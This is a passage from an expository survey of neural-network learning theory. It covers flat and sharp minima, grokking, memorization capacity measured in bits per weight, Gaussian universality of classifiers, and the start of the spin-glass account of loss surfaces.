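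At a load of 0.2, the spikes no longer trapped the simulation. At low temperature, the loss along the straight line between two sampled solutions was lower than at the solutions themselves. A replica calculation for low loads also gave the star shape described earlier for the negative perceptron.

The researchers also tested real data, using 32-by-32-pixel photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 and giving each of 32 hidden units one row of pixels. The load was 0.8, or about 820 photographs, again just below the limit of gradient descent. The low-loss region still had a center and spikes, joined by low-loss paths, but the barriers were higher and less regular than with random data. The center was also larger, since merged points had an average similarity of only 0.84. The researchers did not test the photographs at a low load.

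### Do the two studies agree?

The larger center fits Bae and Jeong's finding that structured data leave more room for good solutions. The higher barriers do not contradict it, because barriers between distant solutions are weak evidence of how many good settings lie near any one of them.

Gradient descent reached its limit at a load of 0.8 on photographs of cats and dogs with true labels, and at 1.8 on random data. At a load of 0.8, the network would therefore be near its limit on the photographs but far from it on random data. This suggests that the photographs leave less room at the same load, which is the opposite of what Bae and Jeong found.

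The most likely reason is that the two comparisons changed different things. The comparison using digits with flipped labels changed only the labels, while the comparison between photographs and Gaussian numbers changed the inputs, the labels and, slightly, the network. The variance of photographs is very uneven across directions, which slows gradient descent in the directions of small variance, and a single row of pixels contains little information about whether an image shows a cat. The lower limit could therefore reflect the training time or the architecture rather than a shortage of solutions. Training the same network on the same photographs with shuffled labels would show how much the true labels help, but the researchers do not report such a test.

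### Does more room mean better generalization?

A network trained on true labels has more good solutions nearby than one trained on random labels, and a lower test error. Both differences could arise because true labels follow a rule, so this comparison doesn't show that having more good solutions nearby lowers test error. To test that, we have to compare different solutions to the same problem.

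In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different amounts of data. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so it is a solution to the 60-image problem too. They compared it with a network trained on only 60 images, and measured the volume of the region around each where the loss on those 60 images stays low.

Fan and colleagues estimated the volume by moving away from the solution in 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the weights in each layer, until the loss exceeded 0.1. If $R$ is the distance covered in one direction, the volume is proportional to the average of $R^N$. The longest distance dominates this average. With $N = 10{,}000$ weights, a direction with a 1 percent larger $R$ counts about $10^{43}$ times as much. The method also misses any part of the region that a straight line from the solution cannot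 reach without leaving the region. They argue that the estimates are still good enough to rank the solutions, because the volumes differ so much.

The network trained on 60 images had the larger volume, but its test accuracy was only 67.5 percent, compared with 97.7 percent for the network trained on all the images. A small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 reached a test accuracy of 23.0 percent when trained on a thousandth of the data and 75.5 percent when trained on all of it, and again the network trained on more data had the smaller volume. A small data set therefore has solutions that generalize far better than the one that training finds, but they occupy much less of the weight space.

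When Fan and colleagues measured each network on its own training data, the volume also shrank as the data set grew, while generalization improved. The longest distance fell roughly as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent of about $-0.18$ for a fully connected network on MNIST and $-0.34$ on CIFAR-10. A thousand times as much data shortened it by a factor of 3.6 on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10.

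Mislabeled examples reduced the volume even more than the same number of correctly labeled ones. Adding about 3 percent mislabeled images to a training set reduced it noticeably, except in a few runs on CIFAR-10. This supports the claim that structured problems have solutions with larger volumes, but the comparison between 60 and 60,000 images shows that a solution with a larger volume can be much worse.

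Flatness was still a useful guide to test accuracy when only the training method changed. Small batches led to larger volumes and higher test accuracy. So did sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which computes each gradient at approximately the highest-loss point within a chosen radius of the current weights. Fan and colleagues suggest that most sharp solutions are bad and a few are excellent, and that training rarely finds the excellent ones because it favors large volumes. But training does not always favor large volumes. In two other tasks, it sometimes found solutions with less volume than those from larger data sets, perhaps because there were many small regions with a large total volume.

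### Flat solutions that never generalize

Some networks fit their training data early but perform poorly on new data for a long time before suddenly generalizing, a pattern called grokking. It occurs in modular addition, where a network learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number such as 97. In Fan and colleagues' modular arithmetic experiments, the volume of good solutions around the network shrank steadily during training, even before test accuracy began to rise. The solution that generalized was sharper than the earlier one that memorized the training data.

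To test whether a push toward flatness could cause the transition, Harwani (2026, *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*) trained small Transformers on 30 percent of the possible additions, with SAM, weight decay, both or neither. The results below are for a one-layer network that predicts the remainder when the sum is divided by 97.

| Training | Runs that generalized | Average epochs needed | Largest Hessian eigenvalue |
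|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 of 5 | — | 0.0017 |
| SAM, radius 0.75 | 0 of 5 | — | 0.00004 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 11,169 | 0.16 |
| Weight decay and SAM, radius 0.75 | 5 of 5 | 3,290 | 0.92 |

Across all settings, none of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalized, although they reached the flattest solutions. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99 percent generalized. Adding SAM to weight decay made the transition up to four times faster, measured in epochs. Each SAM step needs two gradients, so the speedup in computation is about half as large, and in two-layer networks the speedup was at most about twofold. In the table, the combination ended at a sharper solution than weight decay alone, so a flat final solution can't explain the speedup.

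A small example from Harwani's proof shows how flatness can fail to distinguish memorization from a general rule. The inputs are strings of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the product of the first two. A memorizing network has one ReLU unit for each training example, which is active only on that exact string. A general network needs only four units, one for each combination of the first two numbers, and is correct on every string. With a scale parameter $r$ that sets the size of the weights, the Hessian of both networks has the trace

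$$r^2+\frac{d+1}{r^2}.$$

For 100 examples, $d=20$ and $r=1$, the trace is 22 for both networks, but the sum of the squared weights is 38,200 for the memorizing network and 16 for the general one. Weight decay therefore penalizes the memorizing network much more.

The largest eigenvalue does distinguish the two networks, but by this measure the memorizing network is flatter. Its curvature is spread evenly over 100 directions, one per example, so every nonzero eigenvalue is 0.22. In the general network, about 25 examples share each unit and their gradients partly line up, so the largest eigenvalue is above 1. Memorized examples ended up in flat directions of larger networks for the same reason.

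Harwani also proves that, for some weight scales, SAM would push training away from the memorizing solution when ordinary gradient descent would stay there. He offers this as the reason for the speedup. But at the same scale, the general solution's largest eigenvalue is at least as large as the memorizing solution's, so SAM would push training away from the general solution too. The proof therefore doesn't fully explain the speedup.

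### Sharpness also depends on confidence and on the task

Harwani's results conflict with a 2025 paper by Ting Han and colleagues, which argued that flatness is necessary for grokking because penalizing flatness delayed the transition. Part of the disagreement is about how to measure flatness. Han and colleagues used relative flatness, which is larger for sharper solutions despite its name. Harwani points out that this measure changes with a network's confidence even if its answers stay the same. Like the curvature of the logistic loss, it usually falls as the network becomes more certain.

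The same problem affects the interpretation of a large experiment by Mason-Williams and colleagues, who trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of regularization. One kind, augmentation, trains the network on randomly rotated and cropped images. The researchers used the same ten sets of initial weights and the same data order for each method.

| Training | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
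|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 72.0% | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 5.6 | 4,971 |

Both measures are higher for sharper solutions, so the most accurate networks were also the sharpest. But the networks trained with augmentation fitted 98 to 99 percent of the training images, while the others fitted practically all of them. The augmented networks were probably also less confident, which would raise both measures without any other change in the solution. Sharper networks were not always more accurate. Weight decay roughly doubled both measures without improving accuracy, and SAM with ten times the radius used in the table gave a Fisher–Rao norm of 14.8 and an accuracy of only 62.9 percent.

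Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained the network on CIFAR-10 with random labels. As the share of random labels rose from 0 to 100 percent, two measures of sharpness increased, relative flatness from 34 to 47 and the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.03 to 283. The increase in the Fisher–Rao norm is misleading because they measured sharpness on the original labels, which these networks mostly get wrong. The norm depends on the gradient of the loss, and every wrong answer adds a lot to it. The smaller rise in relative flatness is better evidence that random labels lead to sharper solutions.

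In their experiment with two concentric circles, networks learn to separate 50 points on an inner circle from 50 on an outer one. The radius of the inner circle varies from 0 to 0.9 times that of the outer. The networks, trained from 100 initializations for each radius, all classified every training and test point correctly, but both measures of sharpness rose as the circles moved closer together. At a ratio of 0.9, the gap between the circles is 0.1, while evenly spaced neighbors on the outer circle are about 0.13 apart, so a point's nearest neighbor has the opposite label. By Bae and Jeong's measure, the labels have become more mixed, and the solutions are sharper, as their results would suggest, even though the rule separating the circles is just as regular as before.

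## What do random strings show about language models?

A language model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it, so it has no separate labels to shuffle. Ordinary text mixes predictable words with names and numbers that a model can only memorize. When a computer draws every token of a string independently and with equal probability, neither the earlier tokens nor the other strings help to predict the next one. So if the loss on such a string falls below the level of uniform guessing during training, the weights must hold information about that string.

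### Counting memorized bits

A model that assigns probability $p(x)$ to a string $x$ can compress it to about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, a random token takes 11 bits, so a random string of 64 tokens takes 704 bits. If a trained model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, the string takes 128 bits, so the weights hold 576 bits of information about it.

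Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2026), in *How much can language models memorize?*, first released in May 2025, extend this count to text. They separate generalization, which is information about the process that generates the data, from "unintended memorization", which is information about the particular training set. For one string, the memorized bits are

$$m(x)=\log_2\hat p(x)-\log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x),$$

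where $\hat p$ is the probability from the trained model and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the probability from a reference that has learned the general process but not the string. For random strings, the reference is pure guessing.

An artificial language in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) shows the difference between learning a grammar and memorizing sentences. Each sentence has six tokens from a vocabulary of 60, so a model that has learned nothing needs $6\log_2 60\approx35.4$ bits to encode it. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly but memorized nothing needs 20.9 bits, one for the choice between two word orders and about 3.3 for each token. If a network encodes a training sentence in 12 bits, the grammar accounts for 14.5 of the bits saved and memorization for the other 8.9.

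Nobody knows the true process that generates natural text, so measuring how much of it a model has memorized requires another trained model as a reference. A weak reference would make ordinary knowledge of English look like memorization. Estimates of memorization are therefore more reliable for random strings, whose generating process is known, than for text.

### How many bits does each weight hold?

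To measure capacity, researchers train a model on larger and larger sets of random strings and record the most bits it memorizes in total. Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of language models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion weights and estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. A perceptron's capacity is 2 bits per weight with continuous weights and 0.83 with binary ones.

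*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) reproduced the estimate with a model of 2.2 million weights. The model stored 3.04 bits per weight after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000, when the figure was still rising slowly. The same models saved less than 0.25 bits per unseen random string on average, which confirms that the stored bits were specific to the training strings.

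They also measured LoRA adapters, small sets of new weights trained on top of a frozen model, and the number of weights alone did not determine their capacity. Adapters with about 37,000 weights stored 2.0 bits per weight when attached to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and 3.1 when attached to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, challenge the assumption that capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights. They trained one-layer Transformers on random facts, each of which links a subject and a relation to a randomly chosen object. For each number of facts $n$ from 45 to 49,920, they searched for the smallest width $d$ at which the network learned every fact. The best fit was

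$$d\approx2.76\ln(n+80.6)-10.09,$$

so the number of facts grows exponentially with the width.

This growth is possible because the network also has an embedding table, which holds a separate row of $d$ weights for every entity and relation. With 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, the smallest network had a width of 19, with about 316,000 weights in the table and only about 4,600 outside it. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, which is 152 bits per weight if only the weights outside the table are counted, but 2.2 over the whole network. For all data sets of at least 1,560 facts, the number of bits per weight over the whole network was between 2.04 and 2.19 and seemed to level off.

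Another of their experiments supports the simpler reading, that the total number of weights seems to be the better guide to capacity. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 and changed how many entities the facts involved. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough, but with 144 entities and 64 relations the network needed a width of about 46. Although the required width grew almost eightfold, the number of bits stored per weight, counting all the weights, only fell from about 2.2 to 1.8.

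Their criticism of earlier training methods is more persuasive. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the networks had to be much wider. Training on random batches also produced occasional bad updates, which raised the smallest width that worked. They cite an earlier study by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who measured 1 bit per weight when each fact appeared 100 times in training and 2 bits when it appeared 1,000 times. All such measurements are lower bounds, since better training might store more.

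*Local Redundancy* (2026) adds two figures for networks that are not language models, also trained on synthetic data.

| What the network memorized | Bits per weight | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings, GPT-style models | 3.6 | Morris and colleagues |
| Random strings, 2.2 million weights | 3.95 | Tan and colleagues |
| Random facts, at least 1,560 of them | 2.0–2.2 | Basareh and colleagues |
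| Synthetic time series | 1.7 | *Local Redundancy* |
| Synthetic images | 1.0 | *Local Redundancy* |
| Random labels, small Transformers | 0.785 | Song and Ye |

The low figure from Song and Ye probably owes something to the dropout and strong weight decay in their training.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Basareh and colleagues also tested structured facts. In one data set, every relation was symmetric, like "is a sibling of", so half of the facts followed from the other half. In another, a third of the facts followed from the rest, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". A network that finds these rules has fewer bits to store. With 360 or more facts, both data sets fitted into narrower networks than random facts did.

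When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, structured facts lost their advantage and required the same width as random facts. Structure in the data reduced the capacity that the networks needed, but only when training was good enough to exploit it.

### When the data outgrow the model

Morris and colleagues then trained models on increasing amounts of real text. Memorization rose with the amount of text until it filled the model's capacity. As the text grew further, unintended memorization fell and the models began to generalize. A likely reason is that storing one passage lowers the loss only on that passage, while learning a pattern of English lowers it a little on nearly every passage. Once the weights can't hold all the passages, using them to store shared patterns lowers the total loss more.

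The May 2025 version called this change "grokking", a word the 2026 abstract no longer uses. The term was confusing because grokking in modular arithmetic happens as training continues on a fixed data set, whereas this change happens as the data set grows.

Near the point where the text outgrows the capacity, the loss on new text can rise with more data and then fall again. This is double descent, which Stephenson and colleagues observed when they widened an image network. A linear model shows how more data can hurt. Suppose it has $N$ weights and independent Gaussian inputs, the labels contain noise, and training picks the smallest weights that fit the $P$ examples best. The noise then adds to the test error, on average, its own variance multiplied by

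$$\frac{P}{N-P-1}\ \text{ if } P<N-1,\qquad \frac{N}{P-N-1}\ \text{ if } P>N+1.$$

With 100 weights, the factor is about 1 for 50 examples, 10 for 90 examples, 11 for 110 examples and 1 again for 200. When there are few examples, many settings of the weights fit them, and the smallest of these adds little error. Near 100 examples, there is little choice between settings, and fitting the noise takes very large weights. Past 100, the model can no longer fit the noise and averages it out.

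In text, the unpredictable details of each passage may play the same role as the noise. A language model near its capacity can still store nearly all of these details, but it has little room for anything else.

The same peak appears when the data stay fixed and the model grows, because enlarging the model also moves the load past the critical value. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports this peak for arithmetic tasks with some wrong labels. Test error was highest around the point where the network was only just large enough to fit every label, and it fell again in larger networks. Regularization strength changed the shape of the curve, and in some settings tuning it may help more than enlarging the network.

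### Memorization and generalization compete on speed

Song and Ye tested whether a network memorizes whenever it has the capacity to, using division modulo a prime $p$. Given $a$ and $b$, the network must find the remainder $c$ for which $c\times b$ and $a$ have the same remainder when divided by $p$. Song and Ye trained two-layer Transformers on half of all pairs $(a,b)$, with ten random seeds for each network size.

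For $p=107$, the training set has 5,671 pairs. By their count, each label takes $\log_2 109\approx6.8$ bits, or about 38,400 bits in all. At 0.785 bits per weight, a network with 49,000 weights could memorize the labels. But at least one of the ten networks with 137,000 weights, almost three times as many, generalized without memorizing first.

Song and Ye therefore compare two speeds. One is the number of epochs a network needs to memorize random labels with the same number of bits, and the other is the number it needs to reach high accuracy on unseen divisions. For ten primes from 97 to 139, these roughly followed

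$$T_{\text{mem}}\approx2.94\,e^{15.5f},\qquad T_{\text{gen}}\approx8.02\times10^{8}\,p^{-0.45}N^{-1.11},$$

where $f$ is the fraction of the capacity that the labels take up and $N$ the number of weights. (The formula for memorization time quoted earlier comes from a fit over a wider range of $f$.) For $p=107$ they give the following times.

| Weights | Capacity taken up | Epochs to memorize | Epochs to generalize |
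|---|---|---|---|
| 137,000 | 36% | About 750 | About 190 |
| 274,000 | 18% | About 50 | About 90 |

The smaller network finds the rule long before it could have memorized the answers. The larger one memorizes before it finds the rule, so it groks. Memorizing and finding the rule take equally long at roughly 200,000 weights. Across the ten primes, the size at which all ten runs grokked was typically 32 percent below this crossing point, which would put it near 138,000 weights here. This agrees well with the experiment, in which all ten networks with 145,000 weights memorized first, one of them by a single epoch.

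Ten primes are a small sample, and any quantity that grows with $p$ would correlate with the point where grokking begins. But Song and Ye found that adding the crossing point significantly improved predictions based on the prime alone and on the capacity alone. The size of the offset varied with the training settings, so a prediction for a new setting needs new measurements. The comparison is also imperfect because the random-label data also have random inputs, and a network may memorize some examples while it learns the rule.

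The formulas also predict that very large networks should again generalize before they memorize, because memorization can never take less than about three epochs, while the time to generalize keeps falling as the network grows. Grokking should therefore occur only at intermediate network sizes. Larger primes mean more data to memorize, which narrows this range of sizes until it disappears at a prime of about 168, with uncertainty from 149 to 193. The experiments roughly agree with this prediction: a few network sizes grokked in all ten runs at primes of 173, 181 and 191, but none of the tested sizes did so at 193, 197 or 199.

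The text models began to generalize once the training data exceeded their capacity to memorize it. In modular division, networks could generalize even when they had far more capacity than they needed to memorize the data. Capacity limits how much a network can memorize, but below that limit, whether it memorizes or generalizes depends on which solution training reaches first.

### Why 3.6 bits per weight is not the amount of stored text

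A model with 8 billion weights could hold about 29 billion random bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, at the rate Morris and colleagues measured. This is an estimate of what training could store if the data offered nothing else to learn. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) gives two reasons why a real model can have much less space for random facts. Regularization discourages pure memorization, and knowledge of language and reasoning must be stored in the same weights. Training favors that knowledge because it lowers the loss more.

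The number of facts that fit into a given space also depends on the error rate one accepts. Guo and Li study a system that must recognize true facts among a vast number of plausible false ones. If it accepts every true fact and a share $\varepsilon$ of the false ones, it needs at least about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per true fact. This minimum is 6.6 bits if it accepts 1 percent of the false facts and 13.3 bits if it accepts one in 10,000.

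The training method also affects how much a model memorizes. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on three-digit addition in two ways, by having it imitate correct answers and by rewarding its own answers. At equal accuracy, the adapter trained by imitation stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples. When the researchers planted two-digit secrets in the answers, the adapter stored 92 percent of the secrets' bits with imitation and none with rewards, because the model rarely or never produced a secret that could earn a reward.

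Models also store real text very unevenly. The *Hubble* (2025) suite includes a model with 8 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. If its capacity of 29 billion bits were spread evenly, it would store 0.3 bits per token, far too little to recite a passage. But the researchers inserted some passages several times. For Wikipedia passages, they could detect memorization from the loss after 4 copies, but from word-for-word recitation only after 16, so the measured amount depends on the test.

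*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured the probability that a model given 50 tokens from a book would produce the next 50 exactly. Most models had memorized little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, appeared to have memorized most of several books and all of a few.

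## When can Gaussian data stand in for real data?

Random strings were a poor guide to how much of a book a language model stores. In simpler models, however, some quantities are the same whether the inputs are photographs or Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance. Researchers identify these quantities by replacing the real inputs with matching Gaussian vectors and checking which results don't change. They call such quantities universal, and can calculate them from the exact theory for Gaussian inputs.

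### Coin-flip labels and a linear classifier

The case for Gaussian data is strongest when the labels are coin flips and the model is linear. Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, studied classifiers that minimize

$$\frac1P\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\ell(w\cdot x^\mu,\,y^\mu)+\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2,$$

where $\ell$ is a convex loss, such as the squared or logistic loss, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. They modeled the inputs as a mixture of Gaussian clouds, which could represent different kinds of digit, and let the numbers of examples and weights grow at a fixed load $\alpha$.

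They proved that if all the clouds have the same covariance, the minimum training loss equals that of a single cloud with that covariance, wherever the clouds are centered. Suppose the weights raise the output for every point in one cloud. About half of those points are labeled $+1$ and half $-1$, so the shift helps one half and hurts the other, and with a convex loss it hurts at least as much as it helps. The best weight vector is therefore nearly perpendicular to the centers, and this constraint uses up only a few of the $N$ dimensions. Random labels hid the effect of similar pairs on a perceptron's capacity through a comparable cancellation.

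Without the penalty, the covariance has no effect either, provided that the inputs span all $N$ dimensions. A change of weights can undo any correlations between the input components, as it did for the perceptron's capacity, and only the penalty would raise the loss more for some of these changes than for others.

For the squared loss, Gerace and colleagues didn't need to assume equal covariances. If the loss is half the squared error and the penalty shrinks to zero, the minimum training loss for any Gaussian mixture is

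$$\frac12\Big(1-\frac1\alpha\Big)\quad\text{for }\alpha>1,$$

and zero for smaller loads. At $\alpha=2$ this is 0.25, half the loss of a model that always outputs zero.

A geometric argument gives the same formula without any assumption about the distribution of the inputs. The $P$ labels form a vector in $P$-dimensional space, and the outputs that a linear model can produce fill an $N$-dimensional subspace of it. Training finds the point in this subspace closest to the label vector. For coin-flip labels, the average share of the label vector's squared length that lies inside a subspace depends only on the subspace's dimension. Here that share is $N/P$, and the rest remains as error. With 2,000 examples and 1,000 weights, half of the squared length remains on average.

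For other losses, we need the theorems to show universality. The hinge loss, $\max(0,1-yf)$, reaches zero up to a load of 2 for any inputs without special alignments, because a perceptron can fit random labels up to that load. Gerace and colleagues showed that the size of the loss above this load is also universal.

The theory matched experiments on real images passed through fixed feature maps. For MNIST and grayscale CIFAR-10, these maps were random features, which apply a nonlinear function to random weighted sums of the pixels. For Fashion-MNIST, the map was the wavelet scattering transform, a set of hand-designed filters. With almost no penalty, the training losses for all three data sets fell on the curve for independent Gaussian numbers. With a larger penalty, they matched the theory once it included the covariance of each data set.

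Real classes are unlikely to have exactly equal covariances, but Gerace and colleagues found that the covariances looked similar after the data passed through the feature maps. They also built a mixture of two clouds whose variance lay in different directions. The training loss on this mixture differed slightly from the loss on a single Gaussian.

The theorems assume a convex loss, so they don't cover minimizing the number of classification errors or restricting weights to $+1$ and $-1$. Gerace and colleagues conjecture that universality extends to nonconvex losses, which would let researchers use Gaussian data to calculate the Rademacher complexity of a linear classifier on real images. The theorems also assume fixed features, so they describe a deep network only if training barely changes its inner layers.

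### Why nonlinear features can act like Gaussian ones

Features that come out of a nonlinear function are not Gaussian. A ReLU feature, for example, is zero about half of the time. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved that a much simpler Gaussian feature can replace it. They start from $D$ independent Gaussian inputs $g$ and compute $N$ features $\sigma(f_i\cdot g)$, where the $f_i$ are random vectors with a length of about 1. The replacement is

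$$b_i=\mu_0+\mu_1\,f_i\cdot g+\mu_2\,z_i ,$$

a constant, a linear part and independent Gaussian noise $z_i$. If $z$ is a standard Gaussian number, the coefficients are

$$\mu_0=\mathbb E[\sigma(z)],\qquad \mu_1=\mathbb E[z\,\sigma(z)],\qquad \mu_2^2=\mathbb E[\sigma(z)^2]-\mu_0^2-\mu_1^2 .$$

For a ReLU, the feature's mean, linear coefficient and noise standard deviation are about 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30. The linear part accounts for 73 percent of the feature's variance, and the other 27 percent acts as noise.

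The nonlinear part of each feature acts as noise because it is nearly uncorrelated with the nonlinear parts of the other features. Two random directions in $D$ dimensions have an overlap $\rho$ of about $1/\sqrt D$. The linear parts of the two features have correlation $\rho$, but the nonlinear parts have a correlation of at most $\rho^2$. With 1,000 inputs, these correlations are about 0.03 and 0.001. A classifier adds up many such features, and the sum of many weakly correlated terms is close to Gaussian.

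Hu and Lu proved that the original features and their replacements lead to the same training and test errors when $D$, $N$ and $P$ grow in fixed proportion. Their proof assumes that the labels depend on a single weighted sum of the inputs, the loss is convex, and the function $\sigma$ is odd, like tanh. The ReLU is not odd, but the errors also agreed for it in simulations with 200 inputs and 600 examples.

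Gaussian data can stand in for non-Gaussian inputs if certain weighted sums of those inputs are Gaussian. An input affects a network with one hidden layer only through the weighted sums that enter its hidden units. If these sums and the teacher's are jointly Gaussian, the test error depends on the data only through the sums' means, variances and correlations. In *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) prove that the sums can be jointly Gaussian when the inputs come from a one-layer generator, like the one in the hidden manifold model. They conjecture that the same holds for many deep generators.

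Test errors calculated under the conjecture matched simulations on images from deep generators trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The images resembled photographs, but their labels came from a teacher with random weights, applied to the generator's latent variables, and did not identify the kind of object shown.

### Labels that depend on the structure

*Are Gaussian data all you need?* (Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) shows that a Gaussian mixture labeled by a teacher gives the same training and test errors as a single Gaussian if the clouds share one covariance and the teacher's direction is unrelated to their centers. A random direction almost always meets the second condition. With labels from such a teacher, random features of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images gave the predicted errors, including the peak of double descent.

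On grayscale CIFAR-10 photographs without a feature map, only the training error matched the value for Gaussian data. Each label was a linear function of the input plus noise of variance $\Delta$. With the squared loss and more examples than weights, the model can reproduce the linear function exactly, so only the noise contributes to the training error. The noise behaves like coin-flip labels and leaves a mean squared error of $\Delta(1-1/\alpha)$, regardless of the inputs.

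The distribution of the inputs affects the test error because it affects how precisely the examples determine the weights. Suppose half the inputs are close to zero and the other half have twice the usual variance. The overall covariance is the same as for ordinary Gaussian inputs, but only half the examples carry information about the weights. At a load of 3, the training error is $0.67\Delta$ in both cases, while the test error is $1.5\Delta$ for ordinary Gaussian inputs and $2\Delta$ for the mixture. Photographs vary in contrast, which could have a similar effect. Pesce and colleagues attribute the mismatch to unequal covariances, of which this mixture is an extreme case.

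True labels usually do depend on the structure of the inputs. Pesce and colleagues calculated the effect for two clouds with centers on opposite sides of the origin and equal variance in every direction. With the squared loss and a penalty, the error is the Gaussian value multiplied by

$$1-\pi^2A ,$$

where $\pi$ is the overlap between the teacher's direction and the line joining the centers. The factor $A$ depends on the load, the penalty, the noise, the size of the teacher's weights and the distance between the clouds. Take a load of 1.2, a penalty of 0.7, no noise, a teacher of standard size and centers one standard deviation from the origin. Then $A=1/9$, so the error is 11 percent below the Gaussian value for a teacher that points along the line between the centers, and 3 percent below it at half that overlap. If the labels are noisy and there are more examples than weights, $A$ shrinks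 to zero along with the penalty. Without noise it does not, but the error itself then goes to zero for both the two clouds and the single Gaussian.

This failure depends partly on which Gaussian we compare against. The Gaussian in this formula has equal variance in all directions, whereas the two clouds have extra variance along the line between their centers. Adding that variance to the Gaussian gives exactly the same correction, so a Gaussian with matching covariance is still a good substitute for the squared loss. In related work, d'Ascoli and colleagues had found that a rule is easier to learn if it follows directions of large variance. But matching the covariance is not always enough with other losses.

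### Which part of a trained model is Gaussian?

Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* that researchers use "universality" in three ways. Performance universality means that replacing the inputs with matching Gaussian ones leaves the error unchanged. Score universality means that the score $x\cdot\hat w$, the output of the trained weights $\hat w$ on a new input $x$, is Gaussian. Minimizer universality means that the trained weights are approximately Gaussian across training sets.

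Their main result concerns the score, which behaves like

$$x\cdot\hat w\;\approx\;x\cdot\bar w+s\,z .$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average of the trained weights over training sets, $z$ is an independent Gaussian number, and $s$ measures how much the weights vary between training sets. The noise $sz$ is always Gaussian, so the score is Gaussian only if the informative part $x\cdot\bar w$ is also Gaussian.

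This helps explain why coin-flip labels are the favorable case. Flipping every label reverses the sign of the trained weights, and the flipped labels are just as likely as the originals. The average $\bar w$ is therefore zero, so the weights have no informative part.

With true labels, $\bar w$ points in a direction that separates the classes, and a class may form several groups along that direction. Suppose a class contains two digits in equal numbers, with average scores of 2 and 8, and each digit's scores have a standard deviation of 1. If a negative score is an error, the error rate is about 1.1 percent. A single Gaussian with the same overall mean and variance would give 5.7 percent.

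Yaakoubi and colleagues tested a task of this kind on MNIST, with the digits 3 and 6 as one class and 4 and 7 as the other. They trained a linear classifier on the raw pixels, and its scores were clearly not Gaussian. Replacing the images with Gaussian data of the same mean and covariance substantially changed the test performance. The formula that uses the actual distribution of $x\cdot\bar w$ closely matched both the scores and the test performance on the real images.

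The squared loss is again an exception. With a linear rule, the average squared error depends only on means and covariances, so the Gaussian prediction can be right even if the scores are not Gaussian. In a simulation with 50 examples and 30 input components, each with a two-peaked distribution, the Gaussian prediction was correct for the squared loss but failed when the loss also included some absolute error.

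These results are not fully proved, because they rely on a conjecture that extends a theorem about Gaussian matrices to other data. The formula for the score also assumes minimizer universality. The results require smooth functions of an input to stay close to their averages, which rules out the mixture of near-zero and large inputs.

Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, proved that a repair works for random features when the numbers of features and examples both grow like $D^2$ instead of $D$. They compared a label that is a polynomial in a single direction $u\cdot x$ with one that is a polynomial with random coefficients over all directions. The Gaussian replacement predicts the same errors for both.

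In simulations with 50 inputs, the prediction from Gaussian data was always right for the random polynomial, but for the single direction it was right only if training and testing both used squared loss. With about $D^2$ features, the model can learn the square of $u\cdot x$, and the square of a Gaussian number is not Gaussian. After shifting and scaling to mean 0 and variance 1, the square never falls below $-0.71$, while a Gaussian number does 24 percent of the time. Wen and colleagues proved that keeping the real distribution of $u\cdot x$ and replacing the rest with Gaussian numbers gives the correct training and test errors for a large class of rules.

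### The spin-glass account of loss surfaces

These theorems do not apply to a network that learns its own features, because its loss is nonconvex. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues tried to describe such a loss in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014) using a spin glass, a physics model of a magnet whose atoms interact with random strengths.

The argument starts by writing the output of a ReLU network as a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input multiplied by all the weights along it, or zero if any unit on the path is switched off. A network with 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 500 units and one output has 50,000 paths.

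They then make several simplifying assumptions. Each path has its own independent Gaussian input, although the real network has only 100 inputs, each shared by 500 paths. Every path is equally likely to be active, independently of the inputs. A small set of $\Lambda$ distinct weights can stand in for all the weights, and they are spread evenly over the network. The sum of their squares is fixed. For $H$ layers of weights, the loss then becomes, apart from constants,

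$$\mathcal L(w)=\frac{1}{\Lambda^{(H-1)/2}}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_H=1}^{\Lambda}X_{i_1\dots i_H}\,w_{i_1}\cdots w_{i_H},$$

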